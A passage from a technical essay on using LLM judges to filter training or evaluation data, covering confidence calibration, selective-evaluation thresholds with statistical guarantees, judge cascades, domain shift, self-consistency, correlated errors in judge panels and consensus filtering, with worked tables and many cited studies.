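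*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a more worrying result for filters, from testing GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about legal rulings. When none of the options was correct, the model should have declined to answer, but it picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Discarding answers with a confidence below 0.90 reduced the wrong picks, but finding that threshold required labelled data. A data filter is in a similar position when the rules don't cover an item, or when the text lacks the information needed to judge it.

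The answer is therefore different for newer models on some tasks. Their stated confidence is fairly reliable on questions they can easily answer, and somewhat too high when they check a text against its source. Hsiao excluded mathematics and code, so it is unclear how well the newer proprietary judges would do on problems like JudgeBench's. Those problems may be the better comparison for a filter that must judge whether a technical answer is correct without a source to check it against.

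Confidence can also be informative for one rule and misleading for another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured this for a specialised judging model that is not an LLM. Its AUROC was 0.76 for correctness on one dataset but 0.41 for factuality on another, so on the second dataset wrong verdicts tended to have higher confidence than right ones. Builders of a filter with several rules should compute AUROC for each rule as well as for the final verdict.

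### Do probes rank verdicts better?

Probes greatly improve calibration on hard tasks but improve ranking much less. When Qwen 32B judged JudgeBench pairs, *Calibrating LLM Judges* reports a calibration error of 0.107 for its stated confidence and 0.059 for a probe trained on other data. The AUROC rose only from 0.692 to 0.712. Across the seven judges compared, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.02 to +0.06.

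On RewardBench, where judges are right more often, calibration error for Qwen was 0.106 with the probe and only 0.027 with stated confidence. The paper attributes this to the fact that a judge that always states high confidence looks well calibrated when it is nearly always right, while the probe's estimates stay conservative. The probe's most confident verdicts were more accurate than those with the highest stated confidence, but there were fewer of them. Filtering with the probe could therefore suit a builder who has enough candidates to discard many.

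A newer method, *VERA* (2026), also uses the model's activations, but treats each type of verdict separately. On Qwen3-8B it reached an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.669 for an ordinary probe. For most builders, gains of this size probably don't justify switching from a stronger commercial model to an open one. But a probe is worth trying if the filter already runs on an open model.

### High and Medium

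OpsLLM's filter gave its confidence only as High or Medium. A coarse scale loses little if the model would otherwise use only a few numbers. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored texts on 13 measures and gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with each score. About 30% of the confidence values were exactly 0.80, and more than four-fifths were between 0.70 and 0.95. No confidence threshold isolated a set of scores on which the models reliably agreed. For climate risk and political risk, the models gave their highest confidence with scores of zero. A filter's confidence might likewise be very high for obvious junk and of little help with borderline items.

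Other studies found that coarse confidence levels do separate good verdicts from bad ones. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) had a model predict sports fans' ratings from their written comments. The model was exactly right on 50.4% of its 6,166 High predictions and 16.1% of its 4,262 Medium ones, which works out to an AUROC of about 0.68. High was therefore a useful signal, but half of the High predictions were wrong. High meant that the comment was clear, while Medium comments were often brief or mixed, so discarding the Medium ones would remove a particular kind of comment as well as many errors.

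The steps between confidence levels may not reflect equal increases in reliability. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, on triplets where the human annotators were confident, the judge's verdicts agreed with theirs no more often than chance when it reported a confidence of 4 out of 5.

A more basic problem is that some models hardly use the middle of the confidence scale. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) had seven models label 1,097 descriptions of laboratory tests with High, Medium or Low confidence. When confidence was High, no model disagreed with the reference labels more than 5% of the time. Only two models ever used Medium, and their disagreement rates at that level were 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for GPT-OSS 20B. If a model never uses Medium, a cutoff between High and Medium lets everything through.

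This also limits what OpsLLM's gate could have achieved, since only about 6% of its verdicts were Medium. Suppose 10% of its verdicts were wrong. Even if every Medium verdict was wrong, discarding them would leave about 4% of the High verdicts wrong. If a third were wrong, as with Claude in the bioassay study, discarding them would only lower the error rate from 10% to about 8.5%. He and colleagues don't report whether High verdicts were more accurate than Medium ones. They could have checked this on the seed pairs, although the final rules left few Medium verdicts to count.

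### Requiring a rationale grounded in a rule

OpsLLM requires a rule-based rationale for High confidence, so people can check whether a rating meets that definition. For example, if the model rejects a pair with High confidence because the answer is only a link, a reviewer can confirm that the rule exists and that the answer is only a link.

*Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) takes a similar approach, asking the model for one sentence that links each label to the source text. It accepts a label only if the model states High confidence and doesn't flag the case for human review. The paper describes the confidence level as a self-assessment that ranks cases, not as a calibrated probability, which is also the safest way to read OpsLLM's High rating.

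Qi and colleagues tested whether a judge's mistakes can be detected from its written rationale. Their judges broke a text into claims, checked each one against a source document, and gave a verdict. A small statistical model, fitted to labelled verdicts, then estimated confidence from features of the rationale, such as how many steps supported the verdict and whether the quotations appeared in the source.

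For GPT-4.1-mini, using this method instead of token probability raised the AUROC from 0.37 to 0.72 on news summaries, from 0.52 to 0.74 on general factual claims and from 0.51 to 0.91 on scientific ones. The method needs no extra calls to the judge. On three of the company's own rules, it used GPT-5.4-mini's analyses to flag about a fifth of the verdicts for human review and caught 71% to 88% of the errors, with the threshold chosen to give the best separation.

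A builder could apply the same idea to a filter by checking automatically that each High verdict cites an existing rule and quotes words that appear in the item. The measure of how many steps support the verdict would need to change, because if an item breaks one rule out of five, four of the five steps will seem to count against rejecting it, even though rejection is correct.

But a consistent rationale can still be wrong. In 59% of GPT-4.1-mini's errors on general factual claims, at least 80% of the steps in its analysis supported the verdict. The model had misread the evidence or misjudged a borderline claim, then reasoned consistently from there. A filter could likewise cite the rules on relevance, specificity and detail to accept, with High confidence, the earlier example answer with the outdated server command. Neither the stated confidence nor the rationale would alert the builders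 to the outdated command, but an expert who labelled the pair independently might notice it.

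## How is the confidence threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

A stated confidence of 95% rarely means an error rate of 5%, so builders need expert labels to find out how often a filter is wrong above any given threshold. Raising the threshold usually removes errors, but it also lowers coverage. Jung and colleagues measured this trade-off for LLM judges that had to pick the better of two chatbot answers:

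| Target agreement with people | Agreement achieved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% |

To reach 90% agreement, the judges had to leave more than two-thirds of the comparisons undecided.

### Choosing the threshold

Jung and colleagues call their method selective evaluation. It needs a calibration set, meaning expert-labelled items that played no part in writing the rules, and two numbers chosen in advance. The tolerance α is the largest acceptable share of confident verdicts that disagree with the experts. The error level δ is the acceptable risk that an unlucky calibration set leads to a threshold that exceeds the tolerance. The procedure is as follows:

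1. For a threshold λ, count the n items whose confidence is at least λ, and the k of those on which the filter disagrees with the expert. The observed disagreement rate is k/n.
2. Compute an upper bound on the true rate. This is the largest rate R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ, where Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements in n items if each has probability R. With any higher rate, k or fewer disagreements would occur less than a fraction δ of the time.
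3. Start with the strictest threshold and move down for as long as the bound is at most α.
4. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

Their theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold λ̂ satisfies

P(verdict matches the expert | confidence ≥ λ̂) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose α is 0.05, δ is 0.1 and the calibration set has 400 items. The counts might look like this:

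| Threshold | Confident items | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 3.8% | pass |
| 0.95 | 120 | 2 | 1.7% | 4.4% | pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 4.6% | pass |
| 0.85 | 240 | 8 | 3.3% | 5.4% | fail |
| 0.80 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 4.7% | not tested |

The builders would use a threshold of 0.90, which gives 50% coverage. One more disagreement among those 200 items, for a total of six, would have raised the bound from 4.59% to 5.21%, and 0.90 would have failed even though the observed rate would have been only 3%. The reason is that if the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 200 would contain six or fewer disagreements about 12% of the time, more than the 10% risk the builders accepted. It would contain five or fewer only about 6% of the time.

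In the example, a threshold of 0.80 would also have passed, but the procedure stops before reaching it because every extra test is another chance to pass by luck. The procedure can choose a threshold that is too loose only if it passes the first one whose true rate exceeds α, and the chance of that is at most δ. Builders who searched all the thresholds for the best result would need a larger safety margin.

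At these settings, a threshold needs at least 45 confident items to pass with no disagreements and 77 to pass with one. The strictest threshold on the list must therefore let through at least 45 items, or the procedure will stop immediately. With only High and Medium confidence, as in OpsLLM, only one test is useful. A filter that gave 280 High verdicts on fresh pairs could disagree with the experts on up to eight of them and still pass.

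### Cascades of judges

A cascade starts with a cheap judge and passes an item to a stronger one only when the cheap judge's confidence is below its threshold. If the last judge's confidence is also below its threshold, the item gets no verdict.

To set the thresholds for three judges, Jung and colleagues run the procedure on each in turn with an error level of δ/3. After each run, they remove the calibration items on which that judge was confident and use the rest for the next judge. The chance that any judge's disagreement rate exceeds the tolerance is at most δ. The cascade's overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. But a cascade needs more labels than a single judge. With δ = 0.1 split three ways, each judge needs 67 confident items without a disagreement instead of 45, and the later judges have only the leftover items.

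Cascades can be much cheaper than using a strong judge for every item. On the chatbot comparisons, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it judged every pair. A cascade of three weaker models met a target of 80% agreement in 90.8% of runs, with 68.3% coverage and about an eighth of the cost. But the saving depends on how the judges compute their confidence. At a target of 85%, a cascade that included GPT-4-turbo cost 0.66 times as much as a single GPT-4-turbo call per item when each judge used one simulated annotator. With five, it cost 2.85 times as much, and coverage rose only from 60.9% to 63.2%.

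Database researchers use cascades for the same kind of yes-or-no filtering, but they often define accuracy differently. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki, 2026) uses a small model for the easy documents and measures accuracy as agreement with what the large model would have answered. If the cascade agrees with the large model on 90% of documents and the large model agrees with experts on 90%, the cascade's agreement with the experts could be as low as 80%.

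Their method was 1.6 to 2.0 times as fast as the best earlier one and met a 90% target on 95% of queries. Part of the speed comes from adding a safety margin only where labelled examples are scarce. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) describes a more cautious cascade that can guarantee precision or recall instead of overall accuracy. This is useful for a data filter, whose builders usually care more about one kind of error than the other.

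### Does the guarantee hold in practice?

Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90% agreement and δ = 0.1. They split the data at random 1,000 times, each time using 500 items for calibration and the rest for testing.

| Method | Runs that met the target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure, cascade of three judges | 90.8% | 55.7% |
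| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set by the observed rate | 47.5% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold fixed at 0.9 | 42.0% | 89.6% |

The middle row shows the results without the upper bound. A threshold whose observed disagreement rate is just under 10% has a true rate above 10% about half the time. With the bound, the procedure was far more reliable and coverage was only two points lower, though these differences are partly due to comparing a cascade with a single judge.

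The last row shows the result when builders assume that a confidence of 0.9 means 90% agreement. The 42.0% seems too high, because elsewhere the paper reports that GPT-4-turbo matched the human majority on at most 78.8% of the summary pairs. Even if all of those correct verdicts had passed the threshold, only about 88% of the accepted verdicts would have been correct. The two results may come from different subsets of the data. The differences between methods were larger on the chatbot comparisons, where the target was 85%. The full procedure met that target in 91.0% of runs, the observed rate in 54.4%, and the fixed threshold in 0.1%.

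A later test with newer judges was less successful. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applied the procedure to four datasets, using two cascades that ended with GPT-OSS-120B. With simulated annotators, the cascades met an 85% target in 37.0% to 90.8% of runs, although δ was again 0.1.

Jin and colleagues say the guarantee requires confidence scores that rise steadily with agreement, and they blame scores that don't. They trained a small network to produce better-ordered scores, which raised the success rates to between 42.8% and 94.8%. But the guarantee should hold even for badly ordered scores, which should only reduce coverage, because the argument for stopping at the first failure doesn't depend on how the rates behave further down the list.

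Chance explains some of the shortfall, because each run measures agreement on a limited test set, where it can fall below 85% even if the true rate is higher. But chance can't explain the worst case, a dataset on which the cascades using token probability as the confidence score accepted 59% and 72% of the items and never met the target in 1,000 runs. These experiments probably departed from the theorem's conditions in some way. Builders who use the procedure should therefore check the result on a held-out set, since an implementation mistake can void the guarantee without any warning.

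Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) find the procedure too cautious and, in *SCOPE*, propose allowing up to αn − 1 disagreements among n confident items. With 200 items and a tolerance of 5%, their rule would allow nine disagreements instead of five, but its guarantee covers only the average over many possible calibration sets. In their tests with a tolerance of 10%, disagreement averaged 9.7% to 9.9%, so a good share of individual runs probably exceeded the limit. A builder calibrates only once, which is a good reason to prefer the stricter rule when there are enough labels for it.

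### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to confident acceptances and rejections combined, so it doesn't show what fraction of the kept items are good. OpsLLM's joint agreement rate has the same limitation. Suppose the 200 confident verdicts in the example are 160 rejections and 40 acceptances, and all five disagreements are among the acceptances. The filter passes the test, but 5 of the 40 items it keeps (12.5%) are bad.

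Running the procedure on the acceptances alone fixes this, but takes more labels if the filter rejects most of the pool. If a fresh sample of 1,000 pairs has 230 confident acceptances, the filter could pass with up to six bad pairs among those 230. The same problem arises with topics. A filter could be wrong on 2% of pairs about databases and 20% of pairs about networking and still be within the tolerance overall if networking is rare. Builders who need a guarantee for each topic have to test each one separately, on at least 45 confident items.

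Builders have to freeze the rules before calibration begins because, as with a held-out set, if they use the calibration items to revise the rules, they need to label new items. They also need a new calibration set after changing the model, prompt or examples, even if nobody looked at the old set, because such a change can alter both the verdicts and the confidence scores.

Finally, the calibration items have to be a random sample of the data that the filter will judge. A sample that over-represents some sources, as OpsLLM's weighted seed set may, doesn't meet this condition. Jung and colleagues tested a small departure from it by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on answers from another. The cascade still met every target in more than 90% of runs, as the first table of this section shows. But both groups' answers came from the same collection of conversations,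 so this was a smaller change than going from software manuals to forum posts.

### Moving to a new domain

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested larger changes, using judges that scored answers in eight domains, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. For each pair of domains, they fitted a correction to the judge's confidence scores in one domain and applied it in the other. They did this 1,176 times with 13 judges.

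In the main set of 448 transfers, a standard two-parameter correction called Platt scaling made the scores less accurate than leaving them alone in 34% of cases when fitted on the old domain. Temperature scaling, a simpler one-parameter correction, did so in 13% of cases. Fitting on 16 labelled items from the new domain instead helped Platt scaling more, reducing its rate to 12%, while the rate for temperature scaling fell to 9%.

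The eight judges in the main set were small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Four somewhat stronger judges already had better scores, and Platt scaling from another domain made those scores worse 55% of the time. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores worse on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain improved them. The Sonnet result comes from one judge and few items, but it suggests that Platt scaling from another domain can do more harm when the judge is already good.

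Afrin and Shihab found that the difference in the judge's accuracy between the old and new domains is only a weak warning sign that Platt scaling will do harm. The correlation between this accuracy gap and the harm was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. The judge can be equally accurate in two domains even though its high confidence goes with right verdicts in one and wrong verdicts in the other.

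These corrections mostly leave the ranking of items unchanged but change which items pass a fixed threshold. When the researchers accepted every answer scoring at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains reduced coverage from 74% to 37% and made the decisions worse overall.

Choosing a new threshold in each new domain is therefore safer than reusing an old one. This takes more than the 16 labels that were enough to improve the scores, because even if a filter agreed with the experts on all 16 items, the upper bound on its disagreement rate would be 13.4%.

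### Discarding or escalating uncertain items

Once the threshold is set, builders have to decide what to do with the items below it. Discarding them, as OpsLLM did, takes no labour but changes the mix of items in the dataset. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human votes on each of 600 chatbot comparisons. On average, 90.2% of people voted with the majority when the cascade gave a verdict, but only 81.5% did when it abstained. So the cascade tended to abstain where people disagreed more. Discarding those cases would leave fewer of the close calls that a model trained or tested on the dataset may need to handle.

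Filtering doesn't always remove hard examples disproportionately. *PADMÉ* (2026), which builds pairs for testing judges of AI agents, used two LLM judges to filter its pairs. The filtering raised agreement on the labels, but the annotators' average confidence rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2. But the judges removed just 46 pairs, too few to rule out a modest tendency to remove the hard ones.

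In *AutoMalDesc*, Apostu, Preda and colleagues (2025) discarded more than a third of their model-labeled scripts through filtering. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on 900 verified scripts, then had it label 157,126 more as malicious or harmless to produce training data for the next version of the model. They discarded a script if the probability of its label was below 90%. Other filters removed unusable outputs and scripts whose label changed between runs, leaving 101,277 scripts.

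The threshold accounts for only part of that loss. In a separate comparison, it kept between 86.5% and 95.2% of the scripts, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the model's output. Subtracting the losses reported for the other filters suggests that the threshold removed roughly 16,000 to 19,000 scripts. A 99% threshold would have removed up to about 35% of the data, and Apostu and colleagues found that stricter thresholds also reduced the variety of malware. Even with the 90% threshold, the filters together kept 87% of the Python scripts but only 54% of the JavaScript and PowerShell ones.

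The paper's comparison of thresholds gives the share of data that each one keeps, but not the share of wrong labels among the scripts that pass. The 90% threshold therefore doesn't guarantee any particular level of accuracy. Before any threshold was applied, the model was right about 89% of the time on a test set of 3,636 scripts with verified labels. Setting some of those scripts aside for calibration would have shown how much the threshold improved accuracy.

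Escalation keeps more of the hard items if the next judge has something the first one lacked. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), judges checked answers to factual questions from memory, then searched the web and judged again when they were unsure. With a tolerance of 20%, this raised one small model's coverage from 7% to 82% on questions people had typed into Google. With a tolerance of 5%, coverage on the same questions was at most 1% for every judge, even with web search. For 14% to 29% of items, the search results made the judge less sure. The procedure also tries many pairs of thresholds, so its guarantee is strict only with a correction for trying so many, and the main results leave out that correction.

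Human review is more dependable but slower. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* suggests sending low-confidence labels to human curators along with the model's reasoning. Curators would also review high-confidence labels that contradict an existing database, which would catch some of the mistakes that pass the threshold.

The expert's workload depends on the filter's coverage. At the 55.7% coverage in Jung and colleagues' summary test, an expert working at the same pace as in OpsLLM would need about 36 hours to read the uncertain items among 10,000 candidates, instead of about 81 hours for all of them. If 36 hours is too long, the expert could read a random sample of the uncertain items and add the good ones to the dataset, so that it keeps some hard cases.

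## Does a filter that agrees with itself also agree with experts?

Expert labels are scarce, so builders often use signs of reliability that don't require them, such as self-consistency (how often a model gives the same verdict when asked again) and agreement between different models. For example, AutoMalDesc discarded scripts whose label changed between runs, and MedFact had seven models vote on every text. These checks catch some mistakes, but miss those that a model repeats on every run or that the different models share.

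Suppose 20% of a filter's verdicts are wrong. If the errors are random, each item has a 20% chance of a wrong verdict on each run. A majority vote over three runs is wrong only when at least two runs are wrong, which happens 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time. But if the filter misapplies a rule and is always wrong about the same 20% of items, voting doesn't reduce the error rate. The middle column shows a mixture, in which the filter is always wrong about 15% of items and makes random errors on the rest.

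| Runs in the vote | All errors random | Three-quarters of errors repeat | All errors repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% wrong | 20% wrong | 20% wrong |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 20% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 15.0% | 20% |

The same arithmetic applies to nine different models that each vote once.

### Repeated runs of one judge

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score each of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did on 92.3%. But LLaMA's scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average score from nine people, and Qwen's at 0.340.

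LLaMA's scores for the same answer typically varied by about a quarter of a point between runs, but they differed from the human score by 27.7 points on average. Averaging more runs would therefore remove almost none of the error. Most of the error came from LLaMA scoring answers too high, by 23 points on average. Subtracting 23 points from every score would correct this bias, but it wouldn't improve the correlation with the human scores.

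Disagreement among the people doesn't explain the result. Nine of them scored the answers on a 100-point scale, and their scores had a remarkably high average correlation of 0.967 with one another. But the judges were weak and the answers came from a GPT-2 model with only 124 million parameters, so the correlations are weak evidence about current models. Tiwari also doesn't report how much randomness the judges' settings allowed, and a model with none would give nearly identical scores each time. The more useful finding is that LLaMA was more consistent than the other judge but less accurate.

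In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found much less consistency on a harder task. For each of 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on that question. The order of the answers varied between runs, so some of these differences may come from a preference for whichever answer came first. Removing the deliberate randomness from the models' output lowered the rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

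A vote over repeated runs needed 11 runs to match the judge's usual verdict about 95% of the time, because the flips were concentrated in certain questions. If every question had a flip rate of 13.6%, three runs would have been enough. About a third of the questions never flipped, while 28% had flip rates above 20%. For the less stable half of the questions, even 50 runs weren't enough to reach 95%. Repeating runs is therefore a good way to find borderline items, which builders can then send to an expert.

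These figures measure how well a few runs predict the result of 50 runs by the same judge, and Yagubyan collected no human verdicts. But comparing the two judges shows that a stable verdict can still be wrong. Even after 50 votes each, the judges reached the same majority verdict on only 22 of the 29 questions, for a kappa of 0.51. On three of the other seven, GPT-4.1-mini called a tie and GPT-4o-mini picked a winner. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Voting had removed most of the randomness, so most of these differences probably come from the model or the prompt.

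### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel of different models should do better than one model repeated, but only if their errors differ. Researchers measure this with the error correlation ρ, which is 0 if the judges' mistakes are independent and 1 if they are always wrong on the same items. The number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information is roughly

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

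where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average over all pairs of them. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine models from seven developers was worth about two independent votes. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority label from 100 people counted as correct. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by voting. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8% alone. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, but they were wrong on 9.1% of those.

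Many of these items are ambiguous, so a "wrong" verdict may be the view of a large minority of people. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 items. But even on those, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes, and it was worth 2.0 on RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is meant to be clearly better.

Stronger models seem to share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The models averaged 92% accuracy, and their error correlation was 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent.

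Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the benchmark. If a reference label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right appears to make the same error. With judges this accurate, a few bad labels matter a lot. If half of the apparent errors were really bad labels, that alone would produce a correlation of nearly 0.5. Hossain and colleagues added random label errors to test their estimate for ten weaker judges and found little change, but bad labels would matter much less for those judges because they were wrong so often.

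Choosing models from different developers only modestly reduces the correlation between their errors. On Kohli's main dataset, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. The gap was wider on RewardBench, at 0.11. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between pairs of Gemini models (0.40) and pairs of leading models from different companies (0.42).

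Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel's errors more independent, but the panel can still be less accurate than its strongest models. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel's equivalent number of independent votes on RewardBench rose from 1.9 to 3.8. Its majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the three strongest models. More sophisticated ways of combining votes don't help much either. In Kohli's tests, the established methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one with independent errors.

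On three of Kohli's four datasets, the best single judge clearly beat the panel. Finding that judge requires correct labels, but builders with a seed set already have some. They can use those labels to compare the best single judge with the panel before paying for nine verdicts on every item.

### When judges agree with each other more than with people

Two studies in specialised fields compared agreement among LLM judges with agreement among people. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, 2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three LLM judges then rated how thorough each step of the analysis was. Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (*NORMASTCU*, 2026) had four auditors at Brazil's federal audit court rate whether documents were relevant to a search, and compared their ratings with those from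 three LLMs, each run with two prompts.

| Study and measure | Judges with each other | People with each other | Judges with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari (correlation) | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.28 and 0.34 |
| Raina and colleagues (alpha; rank correlation in last column) | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| Fernandes and colleagues (weighted kappa) | 0.63 to 0.91 | 0.55 to 0.73 | 0.32 to 0.53 |

In all three studies, the judges agreed with each other more than they agreed with people. They may have shared a standard that the people didn't use. In Han and Kim's experiment, rewriting unclear rules brought the judges closer to each other but not to the experts, which suggests how this can happen.

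The legal study is weaker evidence than its figures suggest. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but can't replace people. However, the students' alpha of 0.09 also limits how well any judge could match them. If we treat alpha as a rough measure of reliability, the average of three such raters has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a judge that perfectly captured what the students had in common would correlate at only about 0.48 (the square root of 0.23) with that average. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is about 70% of that maximum, which is respectable, but Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is only a third.

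Raina and colleagues attribute the low alpha to nearly all the scores being high, and the students' scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time. The pattern also disappeared for conciseness, where alpha was 0.08 among the judges and 0.11 among the students. The study supports the narrower claim that agreement among judges doesn't show that people would agree with them.

The Brazilian data is more informative, because the auditors agreed reasonably well and the judges' shared error is visible. All six combinations of model and prompt labelled fewer documents irrelevant than any of the auditors did. For 360 pairs of searches and documents, every auditor who gave a rating chose "irrelevant". DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed on about three-quarters of these pairs, and GPT-5-mini on just over half. A filter that kept anything GPT-5-mini labelled at least partly relevant would therefore have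 let through nearly half of them. GPT-5-mini's labels under its two prompts agreed with a kappa of 0.91, so comparing them would have revealed little of this error.

Fernandes and colleagues also used the labels to rank 15 search systems. Four of the six sets of LLM labels produced nearly the same ranking as the auditors' labels, on a measure that gives higher scores to systems that put the most relevant documents first. This is possible because leniency tends to raise every system's score, which can leave the ranking unchanged. A filter doesn't have this advantage, because each verdict determines whether an item stays in the dataset.

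### Filters that require consensus

Despite these problems, a filter that keeps only items on which two models agree can still improve a dataset. Suppose there are two possible labels and each model mislabels 10% of items. The table shows what remains after filtering.

| Error correlation | Items kept | Wrong labels among kept items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 3.3% |
| 0.4 | 89% | 5.2% |
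| 0.6 | 93% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

When the correlation between the models' errors is 0.4, about what Kohli found, consensus still halves the error rate and discards only 11% of the items. But the models agree most often when they share the most errors, so high agreement can be a bad sign. Builders can't tell how correlated their models' errors are without correct labels for some of the items.

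*PADMÉ* gives a real example with such labels. Its builders generated pairs of conversations between an AI agent and a customer and told the agent to behave better in one than in the other, for instance by being warm instead of cold. The label simply recorded which conversation was meant to be better. Two LLM judges then checked the pairs in turn, and each discarded any pair on which its own preference contradicted the label. For 150 pairs, the builders compared the labels with the majority vote of three people:

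| Stage | Pairs left | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 150 | 110 | 40 | 73.3% |
| After the first judge | 114 | 96 | 18 | 84.2% |
| After the second judge | 104 | 88 | 16 | 84.6% |

The first judge removed 22 of the 40 wrong labels along with 14 correct ones, which is worthwhile if new pairs are easy to generate. The second judge removed only two more wrong labels, along with eight more correct ones. If it had caught wrong labels at the same rate as the first judge, and independently of it, it would have removed about ten of the remaining 18.

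Shared errors could explain this, or the second judge may simply have been more lenient, since it discarded only 10 of the 114 pairs it judged. The same model had also written the agent's instructions, so it may have tended to report the intended difference even when it was absent. Sixteen wrong labels passed both judges, and a builder without the human votes would have had no evidence of them.

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for detecting false claims in chatbot answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled every claim in 6,448 answers as correct or incorrect, using excerpts from a Wikipedia page. The researchers kept an answer only if the two models agreed on all of its claims, which left 4,873 answers. Two people then labelled 200 of these. The models' labels had a kappa of 0.82 with one person's and 0.85 with the other's, while the two people had a kappa of 0.92 with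 each other.

These labels are good for a process that cost about $50, but it isn't clear how much of their quality is due to the consensus rule. Dentan and colleagues don't report how well the models matched people before filtering. The two people agreed less with each other before filtering, at 0.80, so the rule made the task easier for everyone by removing ambiguous answers. It also tended to remove long answers, because a single disagreement was enough to discard one. Based on the paper's totals, the discarded answers averaged about 8.5 claims, twice as many as those kept. The benchmark is therefore a less demanding test than the original pool would have been.

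The consensus rule couldn't catch the remaining disagreements between the models and the people, because the two models had given the same label. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, and similar training may have led them to make some of the same mistakes. But Dentan and colleagues found that many of the disagreements arose where the Wikipedia page lacked the information needed to check a claim. Both models had received the same excerpts from that page, while the people could look at any page on Wikipedia. Letting one of the models search other pages might have supplied the missing information, but replacing it with another company's model wouldn't have.

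## Which biases of the judge end up in the filtered data?

A filter's errors change the makeup of a dataset when they are more common in one kind of item than in another. Suppose a pool has 1,000 human-written and 1,000 model-written items, and half of each group is good. The filter keeps 90% of the good items in both groups, but keeps 10% of the bad human-written items and 30% of the bad model-written ones.

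| | Human-written | Model-written | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good items kept | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Bad items kept | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total kept | 500 | 600 | 1,100 |
| Bad items as a share of those kept | 10% | 25% | 18% |
| Agreement with experts | 90% | 80% | 85% |

No one could tell from an overall agreement of 85% that a quarter of the model-written items in the filtered dataset are bad. Filtering also raises the share of model-written items from 50% to 55%, and they make up three-quarters of the bad items that remain.

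The rise to 55% doesn't prove bias by itself. If 60% of the model-written items had been good, a perfect filter would also have kept 500 human-written items and 600 model-written ones. Only expert labels for each group can distinguish bias from a real difference in quality.

Some well-known judge biases don't affect most filters, because most filters judge items one at a time. Position bias, for example, is a preference based on the order of the answers, and it matters only when a judge compares them. Many measurements of other biases also come from comparisons, so they are only a rough guide to how those biases affect filters that judge items singly.

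### Length and polish

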